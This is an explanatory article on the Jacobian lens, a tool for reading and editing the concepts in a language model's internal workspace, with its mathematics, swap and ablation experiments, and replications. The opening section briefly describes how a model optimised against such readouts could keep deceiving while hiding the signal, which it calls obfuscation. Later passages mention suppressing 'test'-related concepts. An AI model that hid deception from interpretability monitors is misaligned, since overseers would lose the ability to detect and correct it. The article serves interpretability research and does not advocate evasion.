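# Interpretability tools as targets: reading from and writing to a neural network's internal workspace

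## How a network's internal states are read

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as Claude, represents information internally as long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a person looking at them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It turns such a list into a short list of words, which often name something the model is working with but has not written. Two further questions are whether people can also change those concepts, and whether the tool keeps working once people act on what it shows, for instance by retraining a model whose readout looks bad.

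A model's internal states are a target of writing when someone or something changes what they contain, and a target of optimisation when some process favours models whose internal states score well when read. Suppose a company rejects every candidate model whose internal states contain the word "deceive". It may end up with a model that does not deceive, or with one that still deceives without the word appearing, which researchers call obfuscation. Training involves both senses of "target", because it changes internal states and is also the usual way to optimise them.

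There are three ways to write to a model's internal workspace. A researcher who has the model's weights can edit the numbers in the workspace directly while the model runs. Someone writing a prompt can change them with ordinary words. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes how researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. Claude copied the sentence, and the lens showed "orange". Training can make lasting changes. After Anthropic trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its internal states during tasks where nobody interrupted.

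How reliable a readout is depends on how it is affected by whatever writes to the network's internal workspace. A readout can serve as a window if it often shows something true. Serving as a baseline is more demanding, because its error rates must be known and it must stay valid when the model or its training changes.

### What there is to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, usually several thousand long, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. The list's value at one layer and one position is called an activation. Each layer contains attention, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately.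 After the last layer, a fixed table of numbers called the unembedding matrix converts the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to choose the next token.

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, explains that a concept such as "spider" is usually spread over many of the numbers in an activation, and that each number takes part in several unrelated computations. It often works better to treat a concept as a direction, a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list of numbers, than to look for it in a single number. To measure how much of the pattern an activation contains, one multiplies the activation and the direction entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum is called the inner product.

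An older way to read activations is with a probe, a simple classifier. A researcher collects texts with and without some property, such as being in Spanish, records the model's activations on them, and fits a direction that separates the two groups. Probes take little compute, but each one tests only for a property the researcher chose in advance, and it may pick up information in the activations that the model never uses.

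Many AI assistants write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone with access to this text can read it directly. The Jacobian lens reads the network's internal states, which are not text. A concept can be active in these states without appearing in the chain of thought or the answer.

The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues trace to Bernard Baars in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to the theory, the brain is a collection of specialised processors that run in parallel without awareness and are joined by a small shared channel whose contents all of them can use. The contents of this channel are what a person can report, hold in mind and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues use "workspace" for the small set of internal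 representations that play these roles in a language model. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

### The Jacobian lens, step by step

The lens is based on how a slight change to an activation in the middle of the network would affect the model's output, both immediately and later in the text.

When a model processes a passage, a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer state at the same position. Through attention, it also alters the final-layer state at every later position $t'$. If the change is small enough, the effect is proportional to it and can be described by a table of derivatives, called a Jacobian. If the entry in row 5 and column 3 is 0.2, then raising the third number of the activation by a tiny amount raises the fifth number of the final state by 0.2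 times that amount.

Every pair of positions in every passage gives its own table. Gurnee and colleagues average them all, over a thousand passages of 128 tokens each that resemble the model's pretraining text:

$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{t}\sum_{t' \ge t} D_x(t,t'), \qquad D_x(t,t') = \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

The table for positions $t$ and $t'$ in passage $x$ is $D_x(t,t')$, and $N$ is the number of tables. Averaging them leaves one square matrix per layer. To read an activation, one multiplies it by the matrix and then applies the same last steps that the model applies to its own final state:

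$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm rescales the list to a standard size, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Sorting the vocabulary by these numbers gives the readout, which lists the words that, on average over many contexts, this activation would make the model more likely to say now or later.

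By default, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier. Their pseudocode sums the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. When passages are of equal length, the two differ only by a constant factor, which the norm step removes. For each passage, fitting the lens takes one backward pass (the standard procedure for computing derivatives in a network) per number in the activation, but few passages are needed. With only ten, the lens already outperformed the older tools it competes with. Once the lens is fitted, reading an activation takes a single matrix product, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out. *U-Space* (2026) adds that the matrix is specific to one checkpoint (a saved version of a model). If a developer trains the model further, the old matrix no longer describes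 it.

Averaging makes the result a reading of concepts. A derivative from a single passage reflects both the model's general disposition to say a word and how the model is using the concept in that passage. For example, if the model goes from "spider" to "eight" in a sentence, slightly strengthening the spider pattern raises the score of "eight", so the derivative links the pattern to the number as well as to the animal. Over a thousand unrelated passages, the link to "eight" should mostly average out, while the link to the word "spider" recurs wherever spiders come up.

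In the standard example of a reading, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which the model completes with "8". To answer, the model has to work out which animal the prompt describes. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Similar readings can be made without access to Claude. *J-Space* reports one on Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model with 34 layers, for the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lens output, "spiders" appears at layer 21, ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, and gives way to "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote one of the commentaries published with Dehaene and colleagues, replicated the paper's core claims on another open model, Qwen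 3.6 27B.

Lists like these easily persuade a reader who already knows the answer. Arithmetic is a stricter test because the hidden steps must come in a fixed order. When asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49, which requires computing 21 and then 42. None of the three numbers appears in the readout for roughly the first third of the network. The number 21 reaches the top of the list about 71 percent of the way through, 42 at about 79 percent, and 49 only in the last layers.

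### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The unembedding matrix can also be applied directly to the activation, without first multiplying by $J_\ell$, because the activation and the final state are lists of the same length. This method is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. In the notation above, it sets $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged. It shows what the model would write if all the remaining layers added nothing.

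The logit lens works well near the output but fails in lower layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* explains that this happens because the residual stream has no built-in coordinate system. Each layer can store a concept along any direction that later layers can use, and only the last few layers have to match the unembedding matrix. On the Gemma prompt, the logit lens gives "been", "not" and "a" in the lower layers, and "spider" appears only after layer 26, at least five layers later than with the Jacobian lens.

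The tuned lens, from 2023, also corrects for the change of coordinates, but it learns the correction by fitting a linear map and a constant offset for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which adapts the Jacobian lens to Mamba models, a non-transformer family, notes that the Jacobian lens comes from derivatives and the tuned lens from a supervised decoder. This supervision trains the tuned lens to produce the answer early, using any correlation that helps. Gurnee and colleagues tried a prompt whose hidden steps run from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The Jacobian lens shows all three in order. The tuned lens gives "red" from 38 percent of the way through the network onward, and the logit lens gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea" until 58 percent. In the earliest layers, the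 tuned lens's whole advantage in prediction came from the constant offset, which is the same for every input.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the tools on six sets of prompts with known hidden steps, scoring how high each lens ranked the hidden step. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial for multilingual prompts, order of operations, rhymes and typing errors. The tuned lens found almost nothing in the word-association and rhyme sets, where the next token is only a full stop or a line break. At predicting the model's next token, the tuned lens is best, as its training guarantees, and the Jacobian lens is worst. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature, and it is one for someone looking for unspoken steps. However, every hidden step in the six sets is a single-token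 word, the only kind of concept the Jacobian lens can name.

Nanda thinks most of the Jacobian lens's gain over the logit lens comes from counting future words. For example, when a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" straight away, before it is clear whether the sport will matter. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear later, so a tool that looks for the next word is unlikely to show it. The paper's own comparisons support his view, since versions of the Jacobian lens that count only the current position beat the logit lens by a small margin.

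The same example suggests why directions tied to words might be related to a model's working memory. Many circuits may need to use "basketball", so it is efficient for the network to store it in one direction that they can all use. Some of those circuits lead to the model saying the word. Nanda guesses that training pulls the shared direction towards the one that produces the word, because nothing else would determine which direction the circuits share. He offers this as a mental model and expects the fit to be rough, with missed concepts and false positives.

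### Why an averaged derivative reads well

A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but a reading multiplies the matrix by the entire activation, which is not small. The definition therefore doesn't guarantee that the result means anything. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, a later paper by Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), gives a mathematical reason why it might.

They treat the rest of the network as a function $f$ that takes the activation at layer $\ell$ and returns the average of the final states at that position and all later ones. The best linear approximation to $f$, over the activations that the model really produces, is the least-squares fit familiar from statistics. Its slope is the covariance of $f(h)$ with $h$, divided (in the matrix sense) by the covariance of $h$ with itself. Integration by parts then turns the average derivative into an expression that involves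 only $f$ and the distribution of activations:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,s(h)^\top\big], \qquad s(h) = \nabla \log p(h)$$

The function $s$ records how quickly the density $p$ of activations rises or falls around each point. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions, $s$ is a linear function of $h$, and the expression becomes the least-squares slope exactly:

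$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The average of many local slopes is the best single slope for the whole distribution. The identity goes back to the statistician Charles Stein.

A one-dimensional example shows both the result and its limit. Let $f(x) = x^3$. If $x$ follows the standard bell curve, the derivative $3x^2$ averages 3, and the best-fitting straight line also has slope 3. If $x$ instead takes all values between −1 and 1 equally often, the derivative averages 1 while the best line has slope 0.6.

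Real activations are not Gaussian, as Gurnee and colleagues concede when they use the same identity to motivate a related tool. The theorem therefore explains why the lens can work but does not guarantee that it does. Yan and colleagues separate the error due to curvature in $f$, which no linear map can capture, from the error due to activations not being Gaussian. On Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, both errors are smaller in layers closer to the output. This is consistent with the noisy readouts that users of the lens report from early layers.

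Causal and correlational lenses can still differ in a transformer, even though the theorem equates an average of causal effects with a regression. The theorem assumes that $f$ depends only on a single activation, but a transformer's final state also depends on the other positions in the text, whose contents correlate with the activation under study. A regression attributes their influence to that activation, whereas a derivative excludes it by holding them fixed. There is some evidence that this matters in practice. The related tool that Gurnee and colleagues built, a regression-like lens for words of several tokens, sometimes jumped to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does.

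Averaging also obscures differences between pairs of positions. Yan and colleagues measured the size of the derivative for each pair and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total. These pairs typically link a position to itself or a near neighbour, or include one of a few positions that influence many others or are influenced by many. They then rebuilt the lens from only the strongest pairs and counted, for each prompt, the combinations of layer and position at which the hidden step ranked among the top ten words. The count averaged 18.7 with the ordinary lens, 22.1 with the strongest 20 percent of pairs, and 16.5 with the strongest 1 percent. Results on two-step questions did not improve, and the test covered one model with lenses fitted on 200 examples. Yan and colleagues describe the work as still in progress.

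### J-space and its measured shape

The matrix $W_U J_\ell$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The row for token $t$ is its J-lens vector at layer $\ell$, written $v_t$. Apart from the norm step, the lens scores the token by the inner product of $v_t$ with the activation. Because the vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, the vectors can be combined to give any activation in infinitely many ways. Calling an activation "made of" J-lens vectors is therefore meaningful only if the allowed combinations are restricted.

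Gurnee and colleagues restrict it in two ways. A recipe may use at most $k$ vectors, usually no more than 25, and none may have a negative weight:

$$h \approx \sum_t c_t v_t, \qquad c_t \ge 0, \quad \text{at most } k \text{ of the } c_t \text{ nonzero}$$

J-space is the set of activations that such a recipe reproduces exactly. It is a large collection of cones, one for each possible choice of $k$ words. It is not a vector space, because the sum of two members can require more than $k$ vectors. For a real activation, an algorithm called gradient pursuit searches for the recipe that comes closest. The part the recipe reproduces is the activation's J-space component, and the remainder lies outside J-space. J-space approximates the workspace, but Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the two coincide.

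The lens offers three ways to read a model. The ranked list shows which words score highest, and the score of a single word works like a probe for that word. The sparse recipe gives an inventory with fewer near-duplicates, because once "spider" is included, adding "spiders" improves the fit very little. These measures can differ considerably. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compared a concept's rank in the readout with its weight in the recipe and found a correlation of only 0.24. The weight was exactly zero in 90.9 percent of activations. It is therefore useful to check which measure a publication used when it reports that a concept was "in the workspace".

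Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them by their depth as a percentage. The readout is meaningful from about 38% to 92% depth. Below that band, the scores look almost random and the top word changes from one position to the next. Inside it, the readout is sharply peaked on a few words, and the same words persist across neighbouring positions. Above it, the readout narrows to the token the model is about to write.

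All of those measurements use the lens, so the lower boundary could come from a defect in the lens. To check, the researchers fed the model blends of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", varying the mixture from all of one to all of the other. They then measured, without the lens, where the activation lay between those for the two unblended names. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly with the mixture. From about 38 percent depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Something in the model does change at that depth, though earlier layers may still hold content that the lens cannot read.

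Within the band, a median of about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues counted them by adding vectors until the next one improved the fit less than a random direction would. Together, these vectors never account for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions explains. Most of the variation in the residual stream therefore lies outside J-space, and much of it is grammar and bookkeeping. *J-Space* notes that the figure does not mean J-space occupies a tenth of the network's dimensions, and that variance does not measure how much information something carries.

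Twenty-five vectors can represent fewer than 25 ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the readout at any comma included only about six of the words read so far across all layers in the band, and one or two at any single layer. When the words all came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached. The model was probably representing the category, which the lens could show only as the names of its members. Dehaene and colleagues similarly suggest that the contents of the workspace may amount to a single "state of mind".

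In the workspace band, the next layer's MLP block amplifies J-lens vectors roughly ten times as strongly as random directions, but gives no such boost to the directions in which individual neurons write. A small group of attention heads (the units that copy information between positions) specialises in passing J-lens vectors along the text. This wiring is the physical evidence for a transformer counterpart to the shared channel in the neuroscientific theory, if there is one.

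### A reading instrument that can write

A probe comes with no promise about what happens if one adds its direction to an activation. It separates two groups of examples, and the model may never consult it. J-lens vectors are different by construction, and Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, give the algebra. Write $u_t$ for the row of the unembedding matrix that scores token $t$, with the fixed parts of the normalisation folded in. The J-lens vector is that row carried back to layer $\ell$ through the averaged Jacobian:

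$$v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$$

Adding a small change $\delta$ to the activation shifts the token's score, summed over present and future positions and averaged over contexts, by $v_t^\top \delta$, plus an error of order $\|\delta\|^2$. Of all small changes of a given length, the one along $v_t$ raises the score most. The same vector can therefore be used for reading and writing. Taking an activation's inner product with the vector for "spider" detects "spider" in it, and adding a positive multiple of that vector to the activation makes the model more likely to output "spider".

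The algebra also implies that adding one word's vector shifts the reading for every other word in proportion to the inner product of the two vectors. Pushing towards "spider" therefore also pushes towards any word whose vector points in a similar direction.

The claim that $v_t$ is the most efficient change depends on a convention for measuring the size of a change. Murphy and Brostow note that one could re-express a layer's activations in different coordinates and adjust the later layers to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. A given change would still have the same effect on a given word, but the angles between J-lens vectors would generally differ, and $v_t$ would generally no longer be the most efficient change under the ordinary measure of length. That measure is a reasonable choice, but the network's behavior doesn't determine it.

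A larger limitation is that the algebra covers small changes averaged over many contexts, whereas a researcher who wants to change a model's behavior makes a large change in one prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answer changed from "8" to "6". The definition of the lens makes such a result plausible, but it cannot establish how often an edit of that size will work.

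## Writing by direct intervention: adding, swapping and removing concepts

To find out how often large edits work, researchers make them while a model runs and count how often the output changes as predicted. Gurnee and colleagues used three operations on J-lens vectors. Steering adds a multiple of a concept's vector to an activation:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, v_t$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. Ablation subtracts everything the activation has along the concept's direction, so that its inner product with the vector becomes zero:

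$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{v_t^\top h}{\|v_t\|^2}\, v_t$$

A swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts, a source $s$ and a target $t$, and leaves the rest of the activation alone. One places the two vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$ and works out the coordinates $c$, which are the amounts of $v_s$ and $v_t$ that together come closest to the activation. Then one exchanges the two coordinates, an operation written $\sigma$:

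$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The matrix $V^{+}$, called the pseudoinverse of $V$, does the fitting.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, $h = (3.2, 0.4, 5)$, and the vectors are $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$ for "spider" and $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ for "ant". The inner products give readings of 3.2 for "spider" and 2.24 for "ant". The coordinates are 2.9 and 0.5, because $2.9\,v_s + 0.5\,v_t = (3.2, 0.4, 0)$. The activation therefore contains little "ant", and most of the 2.24 comes from the overlap between the two vectors. Swapping the coordinates changes the activation to $0.5\,v_s + 2.9\,v_t + (0, 0, 5) = (2.24, 2.32, 5)$. The reading for "spider" is now 2.24 and the reading for "ant" is 3.2. The third number stays at 5 because neither vector involves it. The readings swap along with the coordinates because both vectors have length 1. If the lengths differed,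 the coordinates would still swap but the readings would not.

On the same activation, steering and ablation have larger side effects. Adding $2v_t$ gives $(4.4, 2, 5)$, which raises "ant" to 4.24 but also raises "spider" to 4.4, so "spider" still ranks higher. Ablating "spider" gives $(0, 0.4, 5)$ and cuts "ant" from 2.24 to 0.32.

Researchers often make the same edit at every token position and across a band of layers. If they edited only one layer, later layers could recompute the original concept from the rest of the text.

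### Changing a step the model never writes down

In one successful swap, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from "8" to "6". In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model ended the line with "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" made the model end the line with "the morning light" instead. The swap also changed "coming" to "morning", so the model was using the planned ending to choose the words that led up to it.

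Gurnee and colleagues measured how often swaps succeed on 50 factual questions that each depend on one unspoken intermediate concept. They swapped that concept for another chosen at random from the same category. After the swap, the answer implied by the replacement ranked first in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A changed answer does not prove that the model reasoned from the new concept. The vector for "ant" might contain a little of the vector for "6", so the edit could insert the answer directly. If so, swaps of intermediate concepts and swaps of answers should start to work at the same depth in the network. Swaps of intermediate concepts took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

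He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, test whether one part of a network combines what it receives from another with its own stored information or merely passes on a finished answer. Cutting the connection can't distinguish the two, because it ruins the output either way. In their test, the network answers questions such as "Where is the football?", using one module that stores who holds each object and another that stores where each person is. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. He and Wu replace the message between the modules with one from a different input, where Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The output is "room" if the receiver ignores the new message, "kitchen" if it passes on a finished answer, and "hospital" if it looks up Bill in its own memory.

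They ran this test on four versions of a 6.9-million-parameter language model whose modules can communicate only through a built-in workspace. With the edit, the answer was the "hospital" kind in 97 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent without it. The test also separated two other models that differed only in their training data, showing that one passed on finished answers and the other combined information. Accuracy, ablation and ordinary patching (copying in an activation from another input) had given the same results for both.

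Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. When they replaced the intermediate result 42 with 63, the model's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. This suggests that the vector for 63 doesn't carry a finished answer, because then both edits would have pushed the model towards the same number. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside J-space.

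### One edit for many questions

If a concept in the workspace is available to many circuits, a single edit should change the answers to many questions. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sixteen question templates, four each for countries, months, animals and number words. One of the country templates was about the capital and another was about the language. They tried twelve pairs of concepts on each template, and made the same swap whatever the question was. The expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials. When they doubled the strength of the swap, it came first in 101.

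Success rates varied widely by category. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number-word swaps in none of 48. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present before the edit, as measured by the cosine similarity between its J-lens vector and the activation. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small whole numbers outside the workspace, or represent them along directions that do not match the vectors for number words. The failure does not extend to all numbers, since the swaps of 21 and 42 worked.

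Independent results on an open model are similar. For *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) wrote their own code for these experiments and ran them on Qwen3.6-27B. The test that applies one swap to many questions succeeded in 42 percent of 192 trials, compared with 40 percent in the original study. Swaps of intermediate concepts succeeded in 52 percent of trials. The model answered only 63 percent of the questions in those trials correctly without a swap.

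The strength an edit needs also varies from prompt to prompt. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, used this variation to measure uncertainty. For each prompt, on three open models, they identified the word that most often ranked first in the readout across the last ten layers, just before the model answered. They then steered towards or away from that word in growing steps until the answer changed, and recorded the strength as a fraction of the activation's length. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer at an average strength of 0.13 when the original answer was right and 0.04 when it was wrong. Right answers took stronger edits to change on every model and dataset. But the difference is too small to identify errors reliably. The chance that a wrong answer changed at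 a lower strength than a right one ranged from 56 to 75 percent, where 50 percent is no better than guessing.

An edit that is too strong can also spoil a result. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, a public page for trying the tool on open models, warns that swaps on smaller models easily overshoot and need to be applied at fewer layers.

### Whether J-space directions are special

A successful swap along J-lens vectors doesn't show whether any other direction representing the concept would have worked as well. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of concepts without using the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a J-space part, which 16 J-lens vectors could reproduce, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for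 a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance.

The researchers tested both parts, the J-space part and the remainder, on verbal report. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model answered, they swapped its choice for an item outside its ten most likely answers. With all edits scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space parts brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainders. Swapping the J-lens vectors themselves succeeded in 88 percent.

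The lens's definition makes a gap like this likely for verbal report, but it doesn't require the same directions to carry silent reasoning. To test reasoning, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over prompts that hinted at the same intermediate concept in different ways and asked different questions about it. The J-space part of these averages, built from 25 vectors, accounted for roughly 10 to 15 percent of their variance. Across 90 questions, swapping this part produced the predicted answer in 61 percent of trials, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors (60 percent). Swapping the remainder produced the predicted answer in 28 percent.

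The remainder might work by causing later layers to write the new concept into J-space. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the edit while holding the concept's J-space coordinates at their values from an unedited run. Success fell from 28 to 6 percent, and in the verbal-report experiment the same restriction reduced the remainder's effect from 5 percent to zero. But holding the coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept in J-space, where it can compete with the edit. The results therefore show that the J-space part outweighs the remainder when the two conflict. They are consistent with the remainder acting through J-space but do not fully establish it.

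| Edit | New item in top five (report) | Predicted answer first (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

### What a swap leaves unchanged

Swapping a concept does not change all the behaviour that plainly depends on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French" at the positions of the question that followed. The model said the passage was in French when asked which language it was in. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and for the currency before the euro it gave the franc instead of the peseta. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish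 text. Results were similar across eight passages.

An experiment on line breaks gave a comparable result. When a model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to keep track of how many characters it has written. Gurnee and colleagues applied a swap that turned every count in the forties into the matching count in the sixties. When asked for the width of a line, the model then answered 65 instead of 46, and when asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "S" instead of "F". When the model was just continuing the text, the swap didn't change where it broke the line, and no number words appeared in the readout.

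Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the workspace carries information the model has to report or use in a new way, while well-practised processing runs without it. This selectivity may depend on the model. In *JLence*, one person's reproduction on four open models of up to 9 billion parameters, the Spanish-to-French swap changed the answer about the language but also made the model continue the passage in French. Swapping France for China changed the capital, language, continent and currency together, as in the original work. On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, however, it also changed the answer to a control question, the capital of Germany, from Berlin to Beijing. This is probably because the vectors for European countries overlap, so an activation about Germany has a sizeable "France" coordinate for the swap to act on. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the swap did not change the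 answer to the control question.

The reproduction used smaller models, and its code may differ from Anthropic's in ways that matter. It still shows that a J-lens edit can affect far more than the concept it is labelled with. Anyone relying on a swap to change only one belief in a model would have to check whether it also changes that model's other behaviour.

### Removing most of the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token position across a band of layers to test what the workspace as a whole contributes. They kept the direction for any word that was among the unedited model's ten most likely next words, so that the edit would disturb reasoning more than immediate output. Widening the band made the ablation heavier. The heaviest ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from near perfect to near zero, but ablation changed the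 next-token prediction much less at most positions in ordinary text.

They then ran Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. Even heavy ablation barely affected five: answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a given passage, classifying sentiment, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On seven others, the ablated Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than the unedited Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. These were two-step questions, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, summarising, translating, writing sonnets, and trivia questions. The remaining two tasks used the same school mathematics problems. Ablation reduced performance much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps replaced the workspace.

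Gurnee and colleagues describe the damaged tasks as those that need recall or free writing based on something the model has inferred. However, some factual recall tasks are damaged and others are spared. MMLU questions include the correct answer among the options, so the model only has to recognise it, while trivia questions require the model to produce the answer. The ablation may therefore partly damage the model's ability to produce content that is not already in its context. This is possible even though the ablation spares the most likely next words, because it can still remove directions for words the model will need several tokens later.

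Ablation also changed how models describe experience. With the first third of the workspace band ablated, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 narrated their stream of consciousness fluently but in a detached, mechanical tone. Control edits of the same size left the tone nearly unchanged. The effect was just as visible when the models described another person's feelings on opening an unexpected letter, so it is not specific to what a model writes about itself.

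Replications differ on how specific the damage is. On Qwen3.6-27B, Wang and Reid removed ten directions chosen separately for each activation, and 64 percent of previously correct answers stayed correct, compared with 97 percent when they removed ten random J-lens directions. *JLence* reports little difference on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, where multi-step reasoning fell by 35.6 percent under J-space ablation and 31.8 percent under random ablation. That experiment removed the same 40 directions everywhere instead of choosing them for each activation, which may explain why its effect was less specific.

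Even if switching off a workspace clearly does little harm, the network may still be using it. In one of the networks He and Wu built, information could also travel by a second route. Switching off that network's workspace did little harm, but replacing the workspace's contents changed the answers, which showed that the network was using its workspace even though it could work without it.

### An invited review

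In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review requested by Anthropic, Neel Nanda (2026) accepts that models keep intermediate steps in some kind of working memory. He found the rhyming couplet and arithmetic examples especially convincing. His replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, succeeded only in part. They used new questions suited to that model and a lens fitted on 25 passages. Swaps had a weak effect on verbal report, in the right direction, and reading and swapping both worked on the multilingual questions. The poetry and arithmetic replications failed. Nanda thinks mistakes by his team or the model's lower ability could plausibly explain this.

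In the team's tests on two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept had modest success, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy because they used simply related pairs, such as France and Paris. For example, "Paris" may be close to "France" plus a general direction for "is a capital city". A model could then work out in parallel that the question is about something French and that the answer should be a capital, and add the two, without reasoning from the country to its capital. Swapping France for China would still change the answer, so Wang and Reid's 52 percent on the same model does not by itself show that the model reasons through the intermediate step. Nanda considers this explanation unlikely for Claude, because swapping the intermediate concept worked in layers where swapping the answer had much less effect.

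He has more serious doubts about experiments in which the model writes at length after an edit, such as those that remove concepts related to being tested. Suppressing the vector for "test" makes the model less likely to write "test". Once the word is missing from its written reasoning, the text that follows may change, even if the edit did not affect the model's silent assessment of the situation. He still expects some real effect. Single-word answers such as "6" are less open to this objection, because the model has no chance to react to its own text.

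### Good for reading, good for writing

Nanda also expects errors in a J-lens vector to matter more for writing than for reading. If the vector has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the direction the model uses for a concept, the reading is 60 percent of what a perfect vector would give, which may well be enough to put the word at the top of the list. But ablating the vector removes only 36 percent of the concept, because the share removed is the square of the similarity. Subtracting more of the vector can remove the rest, but the unrelated part of the vector then pushes the activation in another direction by 1.33 times the concept's original size.

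Nanda's team ran into this problem with ambiguous sentences, for which the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean". Ablating these tokens had little effect, but steering against them as strongly as possible while keeping the model coherent made it less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Nanda calls these results preliminary and notes that strong steering may simply be breaking the model.

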